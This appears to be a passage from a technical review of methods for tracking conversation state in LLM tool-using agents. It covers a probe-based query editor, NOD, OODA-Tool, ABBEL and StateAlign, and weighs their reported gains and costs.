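The prompted state required about five extra model calls per conversation. On one graphics processor, Qwen-7B took 0.66 seconds to write a draft query and another 0.81 to 0.98 seconds to write the state. Llama-8B took 1.20 seconds for the draft query and 1.16 to 1.25 seconds for the state. Writing the state roughly doubled the time per query, whereas the T5 tracker added a tenth of a second.

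### Editing the query with a probe

The controller gets by without a complete state. It starts from the draft query $q$ and uses a probe on the model's activations to estimate the probability $p_s$ that the user has constrained slot $s$. It then proposes changes by a simple rule:

$$\text{add } s \text{ if } s \notin q \text{ and } p_s > 0.7, \qquad \text{delete } s \text{ if } s \in q \text{ and } p_s < 0.5$$

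Suppose the user wants cheap French food, but the draft query is for French food in the centre. If the probe gives the price range a probability of 0.9, the controller searches the user's messages for the latest price and adds "cheap". If the probe gives the area a probability of 0.2, the controller deletes "centre", unless the user mentioned it. A final check rejects edits that would make the query invalid.

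The controller takes the slots from the activations and the values from the text, because slots are much easier than values to read from the activations just before a model acts. The edits take 5 to 7 milliseconds and need no extra model call.

The probe contributes something beyond the clean-up rules. On logged queries, the controller got 70.8% right for Qwen-7B and 64.0% for Llama-8B. When Dokme and Heck shuffled the probe's estimates between conversations, these figures fell to 58.6% and 50.9%. The controller restored 83% of the requirements that the models had registered but left out of the query. It restored only 13% of those where the model favoured a wrong value, often because the user's messages contained no usable value.

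The controller and the T5 tracker completed about the same number of tasks. T5 did better with OLMo-7B and the controller did better with OLMo-32B, so a written state isn't the only way to get this improvement. But the controller still depends on labelled states, because its probe was trained on the same 22,083 turns as the tracker. And a person checking the result can look only at the edited query.

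The simulated users spoke in fixed sentence templates, which could have made values in their messages easy to find. Dokme and Heck therefore had GPT-4o mini reword every message, and the controller's advantage over the basic version stayed at about 10 points. They also tried the controller on 4,490 turns from conversations between people, where it raised the share of exactly right queries from 16.8% to 32.6%. It did especially badly on names, finding the right value for only 34% of them. If the system suggests a restaurant and the user says "book it", the name appears only in the system's message, which the controller doesn't search.

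### A running record for customer service

Yang and colleagues' system, NOD, records more than slots and values. After every turn, one model rewrites a structured summary of the customer's intent, the constraints, any missing information, the remaining steps and what the agent has done. Another model uses this summary to talk to the customer and choose actions. The full system adds a reviewer that can block important actions, but the researchers also tested a version without it, which shows the effect of the summary alone.

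Across four Qwen3 models, the record raised average success from 41.2% to 50.0% on retail tasks and from 35.2% to 39.3% on airline tasks. But the precision of important actions stayed roughly the same, so when the agents changed an order or a booking, they were about as likely as before to get it wrong.

| Length of conversation | Retail, no record | Retail, record | Airline, no record | Airline, record |
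|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 50.5% | 58.9% | 45.0% | 52.1% |
| Medium | 42.6% | 49.5% | 34.1% | 37.3% |
| Long | 29.0% | 38.4% | 17.6% | 29.4% |

Yang and colleagues emphasize that the record helped most in long conversations, where success rose by a third in retail and by two thirds in airline tasks. The pattern is weaker in percentage points, with retail success rising by 9.4 points in long conversations and 8.4 in short ones. The effect may also be exaggerated because the researchers grouped tasks by how long the agent without the record took. The long group therefore probably includes some tasks on which that agent happened to make mistakes, and a second attempt at those would tend to go better even without a record.

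The record also requires an extra model call on every turn, and other uses of extra calls might help as much. One of the paper's comparison systems has the model criticize its own answer, and another has three agents propose actions and vote. Averaged over the same four models, both reached about 39% on airline tasks, the same as the record. On retail tasks they reached 39% and 40%, slightly below the plain agent. So extra calls could account for the gain on airline tasks, but they don't seem to explain the larger gain on retail tasks.

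The choice of simulated customer also matters. Most of the tests used Qwen3-32B, which often gave short answers without repeating earlier details. GPT-5.1 tended to repeat its requirements when the agent asked for confirmation. With GPT-5.1 as the customer, the record raised the retail success of one model, Qwen3-14B, from 51.8% to 55.3%. This gain of 3.5 points is much smaller than the average of 8.8 points with Qwen3-32B as the customer. A record presumably helps less when the customer keeps repeating the requirements, which real customers may or may not do.

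### OODA-Tool and the separation of state from action

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From State to Action*, argue that models neglect earlier information because they have to keep track of the task and produce the next call at the same time. Their system, OODA-Tool, splits each turn into four stages named after a military decision cycle:

- Observe writes the current state, including the user's goal, the active values, where each value came from and what has changed.
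- Orient decides whether the assistant can act now or should first ask a question, recover from an error or simply reply.
- Decide chooses the tools and their order.
- Act fills in the arguments and writes the call or the reply.

The intermediate states are typed (each field has a fixed meaning and format), so a program can check them. For example, if Orient reports that a required date is missing, the program won't let Decide choose a booking tool.

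Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of five sizes on ToolDial, a collection of 11,111 multi-turn conversations with tool calls. A turn with a tool call counts as a success only if the tool and all its arguments are right.

| Model size (billion parameters) | Acts directly | Three roles, no typed state | Typed states, one call | Typed states, four calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 78.2% | 82.9% | 83.9% | 85.1% |
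| 1.7 | 78.7% | 83.9% | 84.2% | 85.5% |
| 4 | 80.3% | 85.8% | 86.1% | 87.3% |
| 8 | 83.6% | 88.1% | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| 14 | 90.4% | 93.9% | 94.1% | 94.9% |

Extra calls explain little of this improvement. Writing all four stages in a single call achieved about four fifths of the gain at every model size. Sampling four direct answers and combining them raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model only from 78.7% to 78.9%.

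The effect of extra training is harder to rule out. All the systems learned from the same conversations, but the direct model was trained only on the final calls and replies, while OODA-Tool was also trained on target states for every stage. The column for three roles shows α-UMi, an earlier design that divides the work between a planner, a caller and a summarizer and has no typed state. It came within 1.0 to 2.2 points of the full OODA-Tool, so dividing up the task may matter more than the particular state that OODA-Tool writes.

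OODA-Tool's gain over the direct model fell from 6.9 points for the smallest model to 4.5 for the largest. Guo and colleagues take this to mean that larger models can partly do the tracking themselves. But the larger models also had fewer failures to fix. OODA-Tool removed 32% of the direct model's failures at the smallest size and 47% at the largest, so the smaller gain doesn't show that the method becomes less useful as models grow. We also can't infer much from these results about today's strongest assistants, which are far more capable than a 14-billion-parameter model.

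At 1.7 billion parameters, the four-call version took 2.36 times as long as the direct model. Guo and colleagues still recommend acting directly for simple requests.

They also measured how often an action contradicted a correct state. They selected turns on which every version had correctly recorded the relevant details and decided whether to act. On these turns, the action contradicted the state 7.8% of the time in the one-call version and 3.9% in the four-call version. When they merged Decide and Act into one stage, the rate rose to 10.7%. Typical contradictions were using a value that was marked as outdated in the state or copying a value from the wrong field. So a model may not follow its state even when the state is readable and correct, although the way the later stages are organized can affect how often this happens.

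### Acting from the written state alone

In the usual version of OODA-Tool, every stage can read the conversation. Guo and colleagues also ran a bottleneck test in which only Observe could read it, and the later stages had only the typed states and the tool descriptions. On 1,250 turns, success fell from 85.0% to 81.5%. When the user had left out required information, it fell from 83.0% to 78.0%. The written state evidently held most, but not all, of what the later stages needed.

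Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues (2025), in *ABBEL*, make the bottleneck permanent. At each step $t$, their agent first rewrites a belief $b_t$ in ordinary language, using its previous belief, its last action $a_{t-1}$ and the response $o_{t-1}$. It then chooses an action from the new belief alone:

$$b_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid b_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid b_t)$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model, which also receives the task instructions in both calls. Unlike Sequicity, the agent passes no hidden vectors from the belief to the action, so what it has learned during the task can affect an action only through the written belief.

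The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V3 without further training. The five tasks were two code-breaking games, two guessing games and a customer-service task in which the agent had to diagnose a fault. Each model did worse on some tasks than it did with the full history. The largest drops were 17% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 58% for R1 and 50% for V3.

In a control condition, the agent wrote the same kind of belief but kept the full history. Where the bottleneck clearly hurt performance, this version generally did better, so the trouble came from hiding the history, not from writing the belief. The two main kinds of error that Lidayan and colleagues found in the beliefs were wrong conclusions from new information and records of past events that had never happened. These errors carried over to later steps, as in Sequicity. The agents could correct themselves when new information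 contradicted the belief, but by then they had often wasted several turns.

The bottleneck made the input much shorter. After 20 steps, R1's beliefs were on average 27% as long as the full history. With the bottleneck, R1 also produced 24% fewer reasoning tokens per step despite making two calls, while Gemini produced 48% more.

Training can recover much of the lost performance. Lidayan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B on a game of guessing a three-character code. With the full history, the model made 9.7 wrong guesses on average. With the bottleneck, it made 10.8 when rewarded only for winning and 9.0 when also rewarded for writing correct beliefs. In this game, a program can work out from the history which characters are still possible in each position, so every belief has a label, much like a dialogue state.

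The other test is closer to ordinary conversation. The agent has to write a Python function from a vague description and can put up to ten questions to a simulated user. Nobody has labelled the correct beliefs here, so the researchers graded each one by how well the model could reconstruct the user's latest answer from it:

$$\text{grade}(b_{t+1}) = \log \pi(o_t \mid b_t, a_t, b_{t+1})$$

In the restaurant example, this would reward a belief that records the switch to French. If the user's message has probability 0.02 given that belief and 0.001 given one that still records Italian, the updated belief scores $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$ higher. As with SEDST's training without labels, a belief can score highly by repeating the user's words, whether or not they matter for the task.

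With the full history, the trained agent's code passed 51.9% of the tests. With the bottleneck it passed 45.5%, and grading the beliefs raised this to 47.9%. With graded beliefs, the agent's longest input and output came to about 600 tokens, compared with about 1,400 with the full history. When the correct belief is known, a model can learn to act from it without any loss. In the programming task, relying on the written belief still lowered accuracy by a few points, but it made the context much shorter.

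### Training without a separate state

*StateAlign* (Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) aims to make a model act consistently with the state without having it fill in a separate record. The paper first tests Qwen3-8B on requests that lack a required value. The model's reasoning identifies the missing value in 95% of responses, but the model asks the user for it in only 65%. In one example, a user wants to set up two-factor authentication and hasn't given a phone number. The model's reasoning ends with the decision to ask for the number, but the model then calls the tool with a made-up one, "+1234567890".

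To train the model out of this, Lu and colleagues built about 30,000 situations from existing tool-use conversations. In some, the assistant has everything it needs. In others, it has to ask the user, look something up, decline because no suitable tool exists, or stop because the task is done. Just over half of the situations come in pairs whose members differ in one condition, such as whether the user has given a phone number.

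The model earns a reward for completing the task, and each word it writes also gets a score. A frozen copy of the original model, $\pi_0$, calculates how much better word $y_t$ fits the actual situation $h$ than the paired situation $\tilde h$:

$$r_t = \log \pi_0(y_t \mid h) - \log \pi_0(y_t \mid \tilde h)$$

The researchers limit the score to between −1 and 1. The frozen model also receives the preceding words and a description of the right action in each situation. If "ask" has a probability of 0.4 when the phone number is missing and 0.2 when it is available, it scores $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. An invented phone number would be more probable when the number is available, so it would get a negative score.

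After this training, when Qwen3-8B's reasoning mentioned the missing value, the model asked for it 83.2% of the time, up from 68.8%. Its accuracy on the multi-turn part of BFCL, a widely used test of tool calls, rose from 45.5% to 55.2%. Most of that gain came from the new training situations, since rewarding only completed tasks raised accuracy to 53.0%. All five models in the study improved, but they have only 4 to 14 billion parameters. When no tool was available, the trained Qwen3-8B still hallucinated tool use in 56.1% of cases, compared with 59.8% before.

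StateAlign shows that a model can get better at following the state of a task without a separate written record. It doesn't show that the model does better than it would with one, because Lu and colleagues didn't use the same situations to train a version that writes a structured state. OODA-Tool's results on BFCL don't settle this either. Its 8-billion-parameter version scored 1.55% on the multi-turn part and the direct version 0.3%, far below the 45.5% that Lu and colleagues measured for Qwen3-8B before any extra training. Guo and colleagues had trained their models only on ToolDial and switched off the model's reasoning mode. With scores that low, the set-up probably hid any effect of the written state.
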